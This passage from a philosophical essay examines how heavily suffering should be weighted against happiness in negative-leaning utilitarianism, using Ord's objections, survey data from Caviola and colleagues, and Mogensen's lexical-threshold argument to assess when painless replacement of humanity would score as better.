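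Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make such neutral measurements. In *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?*, Griffin (1979) suggested, in a passage Knutsson quotes, that we often can't separate the judgment that some happiness is greater than some unhappiness from the judgment that we would prefer having both to having neither. Thomas Hurka (2010) imagines an objector who goes further and claims that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that the pain is more evil than the pleasure is good, with no separate psychological fact about which is more intense. Hurka notes that if this is right, the difference between symmetrical and asymmetrical views disappears. Knutsson essentially endorses the objection.

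Others think that happiness and suffering are facts we could in principle measure on one scale. Jamie Mayerfeld and Tännsjö both believe this, but Mayerfeld gives suffering more weight and Tännsjö weighs the two equally. *The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, a thesis defending a pleasure-based utilitarianism, concludes instead that pleasure and pain can't share a metrical scale, and it splits utilitarianism into a component about pleasure and a component about suffering. If that is correct, no number can serve as w, including the classical utilitarian's 1.

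### Ord's dilemma

Ord can think of only two ways to put happiness and suffering on the same scale. We could measure how morally good or bad they are, or how much they contribute to a person's wellbeing.

If moral value sets the unit, one unit of suffering is by definition as bad as one unit of happiness is good. The weight is then always 1, so weak negative-leaning utilitarians are classical utilitarians. Ord takes this to rule out moral value as the scale for the weak view. Using this scale does remove the "negative-leaning" label, but it doesn't change people's opinions about replacement. In the bottom row of the table, the person's weight is 1, and they still prefer painless replacement by 150 units.

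If suffering and happiness are measured by their effect on wellbeing, the weak view is coherent, but it faces what Ord considers the main argument against every form of negative utilitarianism. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. Each person would gain 10 − 5 = 5 units of wellbeing, but if suffering has a moral weight of 3, each trade would change the moral score by 10 − 15 = −5. Ord concludes that the weak view would forbid the trade and oblige us to prevent it.

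This trade is acceptable at any weight below 2, but Ord points out that we can easily construct another that is unacceptable at a lower weight. At a weight of 1.5, accepting 5 units of suffering for 7 of happiness raises a person's wellbeing by 2 units but scores 7 − (1.5 × 5) = −0.5. Whenever w is above 1, a trade is unacceptable on the weak view if it brings more happiness than suffering but less than w times as much.

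Woodard restates this as a conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Woodard calls the objection powerful but not a knockdown, because other moral views that people still support also conflict with the principle. But a person who cares about equality can point to something besides wellbeing that has become worse, while in Ord's case the only morally relevant change is that people's wellbeing has gone up.

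### Replies to Ord

Knutsson answers the charge of incoherence by pointing out that classical utilitarians need a common unit just as much. They have to know which units are the same size before they can say that a unit of happiness counts for as much as a unit of suffering. Griffin seems to have thought that this was a problem specifically for negative views. Knutsson's reply is correct, and it means that Hurka's objector is a problem for both sides. But it doesn't settle what w measures, and it doesn't help with the trades, because a classical utilitarian who uses wellbeing units will never condemn a trade that raises everyone's wellbeing.

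The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* proposes comparing pains and pleasures by felt intensity, a scale that Ord left out. If we could compare their intensities, it would be coherent to hold that a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. The pain could be worse morally, or worse for the person who feels it.

Several philosophers argue that pain is worse for a person than equally intense pleasure is good. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025) explains this partly by arguing that pains are self-defeating, since they push us toward certain ends while distracting us from pursuing them. A bad toothache, for example, gives someone a reason to find a dentist but makes it hard to concentrate on finding one. Suppose that suffering counts three times as much as equally intense happiness within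 a person's own wellbeing. Then someone who accepts 5 intensity units of suffering for 10 of happiness ends up 5 units worse off, so the trade is bad for that person as well as on the weak view.

In a separate reply to Ord, Knutsson (2016) argues that the objection therefore doesn't threaten anyone who thinks suffering is worse than happiness is good, both morally and for the individual. But this is true only if the two weights are equal. Suppose suffering has weight p within a person's own wellbeing and weight w morally. Accepting s units of suffering for h units of happiness is then good for the person when h is above ps, and good overall when h is above ws. If w is larger than p, any trade with h between ps and ws is good for the person but bad overall. For example, with p = 2 and w = 3, accepting 5 units of suffering for 12 of happiness makes the person 2 units better off (12 − 10 = 2)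 but makes the outcome 3 units worse overall (12 − 15 = −3).

So to escape Ord's objection completely by this route, a weak negative-leaning utilitarian has to hold that suffering matters no more morally than it does to the sufferer. Many might gladly accept this. They would then add up everyone's wellbeing with equal weights, as classical utilitarians do, and would disagree with Ord about how bad pain is for people.

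Knutsson also mentions the more drastic option of denying that anything is good or bad for individuals, as opposed to morally good or bad. This would rule out Ord's trades being good for anyone, but also replacement being bad for anyone.

Another reply questions Ord's examples of people trading suffering for happiness, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theater on time. Knutsson answers that a healthy person may never drop below zero during a workout, and that exercise prevents later suffering anyway. For a cleaner case, Knutsson imagines someone who is paid to be made temporarily sick in a medical test and spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. Knutsson finds it reasonable for a theory to call this imprudent. This doesn't refute Ord, who needs only a possible trade, but trades are a poor source of measurements because few people's lives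 contain one clean enough to show their exchange rate.

The Center for Reducing Suffering reverses Ord's case. In its version, people refuse 5 units of intense suffering in exchange for 10 units of intense pleasure, but a classical utilitarian, who considers the units equivalent, would have them accept. The reversal works if the units measure felt intensity. If they measure contribution to wellbeing, the people are refusing something that would make them better off, and we have to suppose that they misjudge their own interests. Either way, a theory with one fixed rate, whether 1 or 10, will overrule some people whose own rate is different.

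### Candidate units

The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 counting the smallest differences in feeling that a person can notice, and Tännsjö later developed the idea. We start from a neutral feeling and count the noticeable steps down to a headache or up to a good meal. This gives us a zero and ratios without requiring us to judge how bad the headache is.

Counting steps, however, requires us to treat every step as equally large. If one person can distinguish 20 levels between neutral and a migraine, and another person only 10, the first person's migraine counts as twice as large. Perhaps it is, or perhaps the first person is better at telling headaches apart. The same problem arises when we compare suffering with happiness. If people notice twice as many steps in pain as in pleasure for the same change in intensity, a weight of 3 per step amounts to a weight of 6 per unit of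 intensity. Counting steps can give w a definite meaning, but it isn't obvious that steps are what matter morally.

Another method is to match intensities directly. Woodard notes that some psychologists think people can match the loudness of a sound to the sweetness of a taste, and that people might be able to match a pleasure to a pain in the same way. We could then multiply intensity by duration to get an amount. To find out whether pain counts for more, we would imagine adding equal amounts of pleasure and pain to a life and ask whether this made the life better or worse.

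Woodard tried this with half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, but reached no confident answer. Woodard suspected that any judgment about which feeling was larger already reflected a judgment about which mattered more, the problem Griffin described. More practice or better laboratory methods might help, but the method would still match pleasures and pains only within a single person. We would need a further argument to compare one person's pains with another's pleasures.

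Benthamite, who posts short videos about effective altruism, suggested defining units of happiness and suffering without introspection. One unit of happiness would be the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering would be the suffering of the brain that suffers most, built from the same number of particles.

One commenter on the video wrote that there may be too many natural units rather than too few, since a hundred thousand ways of matching happiness to suffering, each with a different exchange rate, would leave us no better off. Another asked how many particles to use if happiness doesn't increase in proportion to their number. Benthamite accepted both points. A third asked whether the proposal assumes that the two brains' feelings are equally great, and Benthamite replied that the proposal was meant only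 to show that ratios other than 1:1 are coherent.

Ratios in particle units can be misleading. Suppose the worst possible brain suffers ten times as intensely as the best possible brain enjoys itself. A classical utilitarian who gives equal weight to equal intensities would then need ten of the happiest brains to offset one of the most miserable, which is a weight of 10 in particle units. The intensity and particle scales would agree if the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering were equally intense. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses an objection that includes this claim. But nobody has built either brain, and to use particle units for human lives, we would have to know what fraction of the worst possible suffering a migraine is, which again requires comparing intensities.

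### One judgment or two

The threshold argument treats w as a reflection of a person's values and H/S as a fact about human lives. This separation fails if nobody can measure feelings without drawing on values.

Knutsson imagines two people observing the same six individuals, three happy and three suffering. The observers agree about who is happiest and who suffers most, but they disagree about how happiness compares with suffering. One thinks a researcher's joy at finally making the discovery of a lifetime is as great as the suffering of a depressed person close to suicide. The other thinks only a heroin rush, or some happiness no human has ever felt, could be that great. Both might add up happiness and suffering with equal weights and still reach opposite conclusions about whether humanity should continue. Knutsson thinks we should often understand "weak negative" as a label for the second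 observer's tendency to judge suffering more severe, not as a number by which that observer multiplies it.

For such a person, a ratio of 3.44 with a weight of 4 and a ratio of 0.86 with a weight of 1 express the same judgment, that the suffering in the 100 lives outweighs the happiness. If the estimate of 1,080 units already reflects how bad the suffering seems, multiplying it by 4 wrongly counts that judgment twice and gives 930 − 4,320 = −3,390 instead of −150.

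The same caution applies when the weight comes from one author and the estimate of welfare from another. Suppose one author counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, measuring both in noticeable steps. A second author estimates that people have five times as much happiness as suffering, in units that reflect the trades people make. Since 10 is larger than 5, painless replacement seems better. But suppose people accept one step of suffering only in return for at least four steps of happiness. The second author then counts each step of suffering as four units, so people have twenty steps of happiness for each step of suffering. That is more than the weight of 10, so humanity's continuing is better than replacement.

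A fair comparison requires a conversion rate between the two authors' units, and authors who write "10:1" seldom supply one. It is safer to ask the same person how much of one kind of happiness would offset one kind of suffering, and how much of each people have, using the same concrete experiences for both questions. The answer will still depend on that person's values, but the units will at least be consistent.

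### Overruling people about their own lives

Suppose we measure happiness and suffering by people's own trades, so that a person's happiness exceeds their suffering when they judge the combination worth having. The units are then consistent, but Ord's objection applies to whole lives. Knutsson describes a similar case that Tännsjö used against prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If doctors save a certain patient, the patient's remaining life will contain 100 more units of happiness than suffering, but the total is −1 once suffering gets extra weight. At a weight of 3, for instance, the patient might have 150.5 units of happiness and 50.5 of suffering. The theory implies that the doctors should not save the patient, even though the patient's life is worth living from the patient's own point of view.

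A preference for replacement can involve the same conflict with the Pareto principle on a larger scale. Each of the ninety good lives in the 100-life example contains 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, a net gain of 8 for the person living it. At a weight of 6, the same life scores 10 − 12 = −2. A weak negative-leaning utilitarian with that weight would favor painless replacement even if the other ten people didn't exist, and would have to say that all ninety lives make the world worse, even though the people living them are right to find them worth living. The conflict is less clear for people who would otherwise be born later, because it is controversial whether never existing can be worse for anyone.

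At a weight of 4, as at 3.6 earlier, the ninety good lives still score above zero, and painless replacement scores higher only because of the ten bad lives. This isn't unique to the weak view, since a classical utilitarian could also accept a loss to ninety people for the sake of ten if the ten suffered enough.

Griffin thought it crucial whether burdens and benefits fall on one person or several. If they are justly distributed, an action may make sense even when the burdens are greater, but imposing suffering on someone else requires a much larger benefit. Griffin preferred to handle such cases by appeal to justice rather than a general rule that unhappiness counts for more. Someone who shares this intuition might want a high exchange rate between the happiness of the ninety and the suffering of the ten, but no extra weight on suffering in the trades people make within their own lives. A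 single w can't do both, because it gives the same extra weight to the hunger of someone who chooses to stay for the end of a film as to the hunger of someone who gets nothing in return.

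## How heavily people weigh suffering in surveys

Many people can say how many happy people a world would need to make up for its unhappy ones, even though few could state their suffering weight if asked. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, most of them recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Experiments 1a to 1c bear directly on the suffering weight.

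### Falling in love and being tortured

In study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. They then said what percentage of happy people would make it better for this world to exist than not. A second group answered the same question about the percentage of happy time, in a world where everyone is extremely happy for the same share of the time and extremely unhappy for the rest.

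The final sample was 474 Americans. On average, they wanted 75.62% of people to be happy, or people to be happy 74.98% of the time, a difference well within chance. To turn these answers into a weight on suffering, suppose each happy person has as much happiness as each unhappy person has suffering. If p is the share of happy people and w is the weight, happiness and weighted suffering cancel out when p = w(1 − p), so w = p/(1 − p). The first answer, rounded to 76%, gives 76/24, or about 3.2. Unrounded, it gives 3.1, and the answer about time gives 3.0.

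But falling in love and being tortured may not be equally intense. If participants thought torture was three times as intense, they were giving equal weight to equal amounts, and the 3.1 reflects only their view of torture. Caviola and colleagues designed study 1c to deal with this problem. It described mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were exactly equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The researchers excluded four people who rejected these assumptions. The remaining 278 wanted 61.84% of people, or 60.37% of the time, to be happy, which gives weights of 1.6 and 1.5.

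So the average answer still gives suffering extra weight when people's own trades set the unit, which is the position Ord objects to. Caviola and colleagues point out that this position isn't contradictory, but many participants didn't hold it. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which makes them classical utilitarians or very nearly so.

### Do the answers track intensity?

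In study 1b, 356 participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. A score of −1 was only slightly worse than neutral, and +1 only slightly better. Each participant judged one of four combinations of mild and extreme feelings.

| Study | Happy side | Unhappy side | Average answer | Happy per unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, people | Extreme | Extreme | 75.62% | 3.1 |
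| 1a, time | Extreme | Extreme | 74.98% | 3.0 |
| 1b | Extreme | Extreme | 72.03% | 2.6 |
| 1b | Mild | Mild | 64.56% | 1.8 |
| 1b | Mild | Extreme | 81.97% | 4.5 |
| 1b | Extreme | Mild | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| 1c, people | Mild | Mild, equally intense | 61.84% | 1.6 |
| 1c, time | Mild | Mild, equally intense | 60.37% | 1.5 |

The last column is a suffering weight only where the two sides are equally intense. In 1b, the weight is 1.8 for mild feelings and 2.6 for extreme ones. Caviola and colleagues had predicted a higher weight for extreme feelings, but the difference just misses statistical significance after they correct for multiple comparisons.

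The results in the two mixed rows are much stranger. If mildly happy people are at +1 and extremely unhappy people at −100, a classical utilitarian needs 100 mildly happy people to offset each extremely unhappy one, so 99% of the population must be happy. Participants asked for 82%. Taken literally, they gave a unit of suffering about a twentieth of the weight of a unit of happiness. In the other mixed row, a classical utilitarian would need only about 1% of the population to be happy, because one person in perfect bliss offsets 100 people who are very slightly unhappy. Participants asked for 62%, which implies that they gave suffering about 160 times the weight of happiness.

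Nobody holds both of these views. Participants more likely started from the idea that a good world has a happy majority, then adjusted their answers a little depending on how bad the suffering sounded. If they answered the equal-intensity questions the same way, a weight of 3 partly reflects where they place a comfortable majority on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Creating a world and judging one

A pilot study by the same researchers produced a far higher weight. They asked 172 people to imagine a button that creates a new world with 10 people who generally suffer and X people who are generally happy, and to say how high X would have to be before they pushed it. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) reports a median answer of 1,000, which gives suffering a weight of 100 and means that 99% of the new world's people must be happy.

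In a 2001 pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, participants gave suffering even more weight. The researchers asked 14 people whether they would push a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800. In a second version, the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

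Caviola and colleagues suggest that the button makes a difference because people judge actions differently from outcomes. Most people think it is worse for five people to suffer than for one, but many would still refuse to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. Pushing the button makes the participant responsible for ten people's misery, and the happiness of strangers may not seem to justify it. Contestabile doubts that a rule against doing harm fully explains the result, because the typical participant in the larger pilot did say how much happiness would justify pushing the button. He proposes that responsibility deepens empathy, so that the designer of a world takes its suffering more seriously than a spectator does. If he is right, the figure of 100 may reflect a better-informed judgment.

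The questions also differ in ways unrelated to responsibility. Percentages are capped at 100, so weights of 3 and 100 are only 24 points apart on that scale, whereas people typing a number can go as high as they like, and 1,000 is a tempting round choice. The pilot described people as "generally" happy or suffering, which is vaguer than torture and love. Caviola and colleagues warn that framing may explain part of the jump.

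The answers about judging are more relevant to non-sentient succession, because the threshold weight only ranks outcomes. If 100 really were someone's weight, that person would score the future of the 100 lives at 930 − 27,000 = −26,070 and would have to welcome painless replacement. But they would probably also refuse to push a second button that painlessly ended those lives, for much the same reason that they wouldn't push the first.

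The extra weight disappeared when participants were asked a different question. In study 2a, 157 participants rated how much better or worse a world of a million neutral people would become if one more person were added. On a seven-point scale where 4 means no change, they gave 5.06 for a person at +100 and 3.08 for a person at −100. These ratings are about equally far from 4, at 1.06 and 0.92 points. Study 2b, which used an empty world and a full one, had the same result. The ratings can't be converted into a weight, because "much better" and "much worse" needn't be equally far from neutral, but they don't suggest that suffering counts three times as much. They also concern people who don't exist yet, as does most of what is at stake in replacement.

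When whole populations grew tenfold, however, participants again treated happiness and suffering differently. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. With unhappy populations, they always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering concludes in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that most people care more about preventing a vast miserable population than about creating a vast happy one. No single w can describe this pattern because each extra happy person seems to count for less than the one before. Some participants' comments suggest they may have worried about overcrowding, although the instructions ruled it out.

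### One minute of burning

In November 2015, Brian Tomasik paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to answer eleven questions, and published the results as *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*. In one question, a genie offers extra years of happy, youthful and interesting life to anyone who first burns in gasoline flames for one minute. Of the 99 people whose answers Tomasik kept, about 45% said that no number of years would persuade them.

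A weak negative-leaning utilitarian can't give that answer, however much weight they put on suffering. If a minute of burning is 10,000 times as intense as a happy minute and w is 100, a million happy minutes, or slightly less than two years, offset it. With a weight of a million, it takes about 19,000 years. The genie offered a trillion trillion trillion years, and then any number at all, so no finite weight can explain a refusal. People who refuse on principle fall under Ord's lexical threshold category. If they judge the world as they judge their own lives, they would consider one such burning enough to make painless replacement better.

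But we can't count all of the 45% as lexical thinkers. Tomasik notes that some may have suspected the genie of a trick, or assumed that they would spend the extra years with terrible burns. Others may not have wanted a longer life. The question also asked what people would accept for themselves, which may differ from how they weigh one person's suffering against another's happiness.

The answers from people who accepted the deal don't give us usable weights either. Anyone who requires a full year of happiness wants 525,600 happy minutes in return for one minute of burning, but we can't tell how much of that number reflects the intensity of the pain and how much reflects extra weight on suffering. One answer option ran from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years, which covers almost every weight a person could have.

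### Criticisms and newer studies

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the nine experiments. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) praised the work but thought the researchers had overlooked an explanation for their seemingly contradictory results. Reinstein, who summarized both evaluations, explains that in studies 1a to 1c the researchers asked only when a world becomes overall positive. Bruers suggests also asking when it becomes overall negative.

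The two questions would distinguish between people who give the same answer to the original question. Someone with a weight of 3 thinks a world turns negative once more than 25% of its people are unhappy. Someone else might call a world positive only when 75% are happy and negative only when 75% are unhappy, and feel unsure about everything in between. This second person weighs happiness and suffering equally, but both people answer 75% to the question that Caviola and colleagues asked. If many participants were like the second person, that would also explain why studies 2a and 2b found no extra weight on suffering. McDonald (2021) gives some general reason to take the worry seriously, because it reviews many experiments in which moral judgments shifted with positive or negative wording, such as lives saved or lives lost. Bruers's explanation can't cover everyone, because the 37% who answered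 50% or 51% in study 1c evidently didn't have a wide range in which they were unsure.

The second evaluator, who was anonymous, objected that an average of conflicting moral views may not be a view that anyone holds. Answers in study 1a did vary widely. A participant one standard deviation above the average wanted about 93% of people to be happy, which implies a weight of 12.5, while one standard deviation below was about 59%, a weight of 1.4. Averaging percentages also hides extreme weights. If one person answers 51% and another 99%, the average of 75% suggests a weight of 3, but their actual weights are about 1 and 99.

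This evaluator also suspected that some answers were close to random, because the experiments forced people to think in utilitarian terms that they might reject. In study 3b, only 35% of participants judging happy populations and 26% of those judging unhappy ones recognized that the two populations had equal totals.

Caviola and colleagues also warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from untrained intuitions, and say that the exact ratio depends heavily on wording. They point out that people may value more than feelings. Van Gogh may have suffered more than he enjoyed, yet many of us would call his life worth living because of what he painted. If participants assumed that the imaginary people also had achievements or friendships, they would have accepted more suffering than they would have for happiness alone, and their weight on suffering itself would be higher than 3. Contestabile,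 who applies these weights to world happiness data, suspects that they are too low because Americans with time for online surveys live fairly comfortably and may underestimate how bad severe suffering is.

A replication in several countries would help with much of this, but Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none. Two recent British projects measure something related. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues had a nationally representative sample of 300 people evaluate uncertain life satisfaction outcomes for themselves and for others. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) describes a survey that asks people directly how much to value improvements at different starting levels of wellbeing, so that policy evaluations need not value all improvements equally.

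We can't derive w, the weight on suffering, from either kind of preference alone. Someone may think it matters more to raise a person from 3 to 4 on a ten-point scale than from 8 to 9, even if life is already worth living at 3. To find w, we would also need to know where zero wellbeing falls on the scale and how people trade off wellbeing below zero against wellbeing above it.

### Setting the answers beside 3.44

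For the 100 lives, the threshold weight of 3.44 corresponds to an answer of 77.5% happiness. That is less than two points above the average in study 1a, so a small change in the sample is enough to push the average past it. Women in that study wanted 78.4% happiness and men 72.35%, which gives weights of 3.6 and 2.6. At those weights, the average woman would favor painless replacement and the average man would oppose it. Studies 1b and 1c found no significant difference between the sexes.

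The comparison is also shaky because most of these questions count people, whereas the threshold of 3.44 counts every moment. Someone who wants 78.4% of people to be happy might be satisfied that ninety of the 100 lives are good, without applying a weight of 3.6 to every moment. The questions about time are closer to what the threshold measures, but they describe a world where everyone has the same mixture of happiness and suffering, whereas the 100 lives differ.

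The weight must also match the units used to measure happiness and suffering. If the figures for the 100 lives reflect people's own trade-offs between happiness and suffering, the weights to use are the 1.5 and 1.6 from study 1c. These are less than half the threshold, so it is clearly better for humanity to continue. The weight of 3.1 from study 1a fits only an estimate that counts a minute of torture as no larger than a minute of falling in love.

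## Weighing moments, whole lives or intensities

Caviola and colleagues found almost the same weight whether they asked what share of people should be happy or what share of the time. But weighting unhappy people and weighting unhappy time can lead to opposite conclusions about the same future. So far, we have used moment-level weighting, which multiplies every unit of suffering by w, whoever felt it and however well the rest of that person's life went. With life-level weighting, we first subtract each person's suffering from their happiness, weighting both equally. We then multiply by w only the lives below the neutral point, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

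In the 100-life example with a weight of 5, moment-level weighting gives 930 − 1,350 = −420, so painless replacement is better. With life-level weighting, the ninety good lives are worth 10 − 2 = 8 units each, or 720 in total. The ten bad lives are worth 3 − 9 = −6 each, or −60 in total, which becomes −300 after weighting. The total is 720 − 300 = +420, so it is better for humanity to continue. Under life-level weighting, replacement is better only if the weight exceeds 720/60 = 12.

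| Weight | Moment-level score | Life-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 660 |
| 3 | 120 | 540 |
| 5 | −420 | 420 |
| 12 | −2,310 | 0 |
| 15 | −3,120 | −180 |

Life-level weighting gives no extra weight to 180 of the 270 units of suffering in the example, because they belong to people whose lives are good overall. The people with bad lives have the other 90 units, but their happiness cancels 30 of these, so w multiplies only the remaining 60.

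The average survey answer of about 3 is just below the moment-level threshold of 3.44 but far below 12. Philosophers haven't always noticed the choice between weighing moments and weighing whole lives. According to a popular view, things are good only if they are good for somebody. Bramble (2014) points out in *Whole-Life Welfarism* that this can refer either to how well off people are at a moment or to how well their whole lives go.

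Under life-level weighting, the threshold also depends on who bears the transition suffering. Suppose the last generation before the replacement suffers 30 units. If these people's lives are still good on balance, the 30 units get no extra weight, and the threshold rises only to 750/60 = 12.5. If all 30 units fall on people whose lives are already bad on balance, the threshold is 720/(60 − 30) = 24.

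Weighing whole lives also means counting the past. Imagine a woman of thirty who has so far had 6 more units of suffering than happiness and has 10 more units of happiness than suffering ahead of her. If we count only her future, with happiness and suffering weighted equally, her painless death makes the outcome 10 units worse. But if we weigh whole lives and count a net-negative life five times as much, her life scores 4 if she lives on and −30 if she dies now, a difference of 34. Replacement is therefore especially bad for people who have had a terrible start and were about to recover.

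### Whose happiness makes up for whose suffering

The case for weighting moments is that agony feels just as bad in a happy life as in a miserable one. Ajandi, in a philosophy thesis at McMaster University, cites Dennis McKerlie's suggestion that suffering matters morally apart from its effect on someone's overall wellbeing, but adds that the idea is not yet fully developed. Ajandi imagines someone extremely well off, with a happy family, close friends and an enjoyable career. If this person spends a night in terrible pain, it seems odd to say that the pain matters less because their career is going well.

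Life-level weighting can give even odder results. A life with 1,000 units of happiness and 990 of suffering counts as +10, the same as a life with 10 units of happiness and no suffering. Many people who give suffering extra weight do so because they would never call those two lives equally good.

On the other hand, when happiness and suffering belong to the same person, the happiness can compensate the person who suffered. If I have a root canal and then enjoy forty years without toothache, I am better off overall, but I am not if a stranger enjoys those years instead. Richard Ryder, whose theory of "painism" is quoted in *Some concerns with classical utilitarianism*, objects to combining the pains and pleasures of several people because it is always an individual who suffers. Someone who finds this objection compelling, but doesn't want to give up adding across people altogether, could let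 happiness offset suffering one for one within a life and require much more happiness to offset the same suffering between lives.

Life-level weighting also avoids Ord's objection that the weak view implies that trades everybody wants to make can be wrong. If a trade leaves each person's life better overall, it raises the life-level score at any weight. A good life always counts as good, so even a high weight doesn't imply that the ninety people with good lives are making the world worse.

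We can combine the two extremes by using one weight for suffering within a life and a second for lives that are bad on balance. As we saw earlier, a single w can't represent Griffin's intuition that suffering needs more compensation when the benefits go to somebody else, but two weights can. Suppose suffering counts 1.5 times as much as happiness within a person's own life. Each good life in the example is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, and each bad one 3 − 13.5 = −10.5. Painless replacement becomes better once the second weight exceeds 630/105 = 6. If suffering counts three times as much within a life, the second weight only needs to exceed 1.5.

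All of this assumes that we can find the value of a life by adding up its moments. *Well-Being and Time* denies this, and also denies that we can divide a life's value among its moments. If that's right, the figures of 8 and −6 may be wrong even if we measured every momentary feeling perfectly. Some of the ten people with more suffering than happiness might have lives worth living, and some of the other ninety might not.

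### Letting the weight rise with intensity

A person might think that a stubbed toe matters about as much as an equally intense pleasure, but that torture matters far more than a pleasure of the same intensity. The surveys only weakly supported this view.

To apply this view to the 100-life example, suppose that 60 of the 270 units of suffering are extreme and that each of the other 210 counts 1.5 times as much as a unit of happiness. The milder suffering then subtracts 315 from the 930 units of happiness, leaving 615. Painless replacement is better if extreme suffering counts more than 615/60 = 10.25 times as much as happiness. At that point, the average weight over all 270 units is 3.44, the same threshold as before. But we can no longer compare someone's weight with this threshold without knowing how much of the suffering is extreme. The weight on extreme suffering would have to exceed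 19 if only 30 units were extreme, but only about 5.9 if 120 were.

The kind of suffering the transition causes matters too. If the replacement causes 30 units of mild suffering, the threshold for extreme suffering rises only from 10.25 to 11, but if those 30 units are extreme, the threshold doubles to 20.5. A takeover that tortured a few people could therefore be much harder to justify than one that made many people uneasy, even if both caused the same amount of suffering.

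Knutsson describes several such views. On one, an extra unit of suffering is worse if the person is already suffering badly, and an extra unit of happiness adds less value if the person is already happy. On another, the value of one person's happiness at a given time has an upper limit. Happiness can still outweigh severe suffering on this view, because there can be more happy people or they can be happy for longer.

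The result changes if there is no limit to how heavily we weigh the worst suffering. Let x be the weight on the 60 extreme units. Humanity's continuing is then no worse than painless replacement only if happiness totals at least 315 + 60x units. That is 930 units if x is 10.25, about 60,000 if x is 1,000, and about 60 million if x is a million. Enough happiness can meet this requirement for any finite x, but if no finite x is high enough, no amount of happiness is sufficient, which is what Ord calls a lexical threshold.

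The weight of pain could rise gradually to infinity. If pain of intensity i on a scale from 0 to 100 had a weight of 100/(100 − i), it would count double at 50, ten times at 90 and a hundred times at 99. Happiness would fail to compensate only for pain at 100. Even then, replacement might not be better, because someone with a lexical threshold would first compare the amounts of extreme suffering in the two outcomes. A replacement that caused more than 60 units of it would be worse than continuing.

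### Mogensen's argument

Most people would call a lexical threshold extreme. But Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that it follows from five premises that many of them would accept:

1. Completeness: for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
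3. Separability: people who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better.
4. The torture premise: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
5. The outweighing premise: however many good lives we add to a population, the addition makes things worse if we also add enough bad lives, even barely bad ones.

The torture premise rejects what Tim Mulgan calls the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony could be better than a large enough number of lives that are almost worth living.

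Mogensen first shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, so is a single tortured life. Suppose it weren't. By completeness, one tortured life would then be at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say 1,000. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2,000 barely bad ones, three as good as 3,000, and so on, until ten billion tortured lives were at least as good as ten trillion barely bad ones. This contradicts the torture premise.

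The outweighing premise implies that, for any number of happy lives, there is some number of barely bad lives that would make the whole addition bad. A single tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so adding it with the happy lives instead must also be bad. Therefore no number of happy lives can make up for one tortured life.

This claim is about whole lives and other people's happiness. It is consistent with the rest of your life being good enough to compensate you for a minute of burning. But it implies that a human future with even one life below Mogensen's threshold would be worse than an empty one, however many good lives it contained.

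### Ways out

A weak negative-leaning utilitarian with a fixed weight w must reject the torture premise. If a tortured life has a value of −1,000 and a barely bad one −1, then 1,001 barely bad lives are worse than one tortured life, whatever w is, since w multiplies both. If the weight rises with intensity, more barely bad lives are needed, but the number is still finite. So anyone who thinks enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, and accepts the outweighing premise and the three structural ones, must accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen notes that some philosophers already do. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they can't see what is repugnant about it.

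Letting enough happiness outweigh any suffering has other drawbacks. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a case called "Creating hell to please the blissful", in which extremely happy people become slightly happier through the addition of lives that are as bad as possible. At a life-level weight of 5, a life at −1,000 counts for −5,000. If a million blissful people each gained a hundredth of a unit, the total gain would be 10,000, so the trade would be an improvement on the weak view.

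One response is to reject a structural premise. Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability would mean that the value of adding people could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and Derek Parfit remarked that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Completeness is easier to doubt, since some populations may be neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. But without it, the remaining premises still imply that no number of happy lives can make up for some number of tortured ones. Even if that number is ten billion, it could be a tiny share of all future people. Mogensen cites an estimate by Toby Newberry that the expected number of future people is ten billion billion billion, in which case ten billion would be one person in a billion billion.

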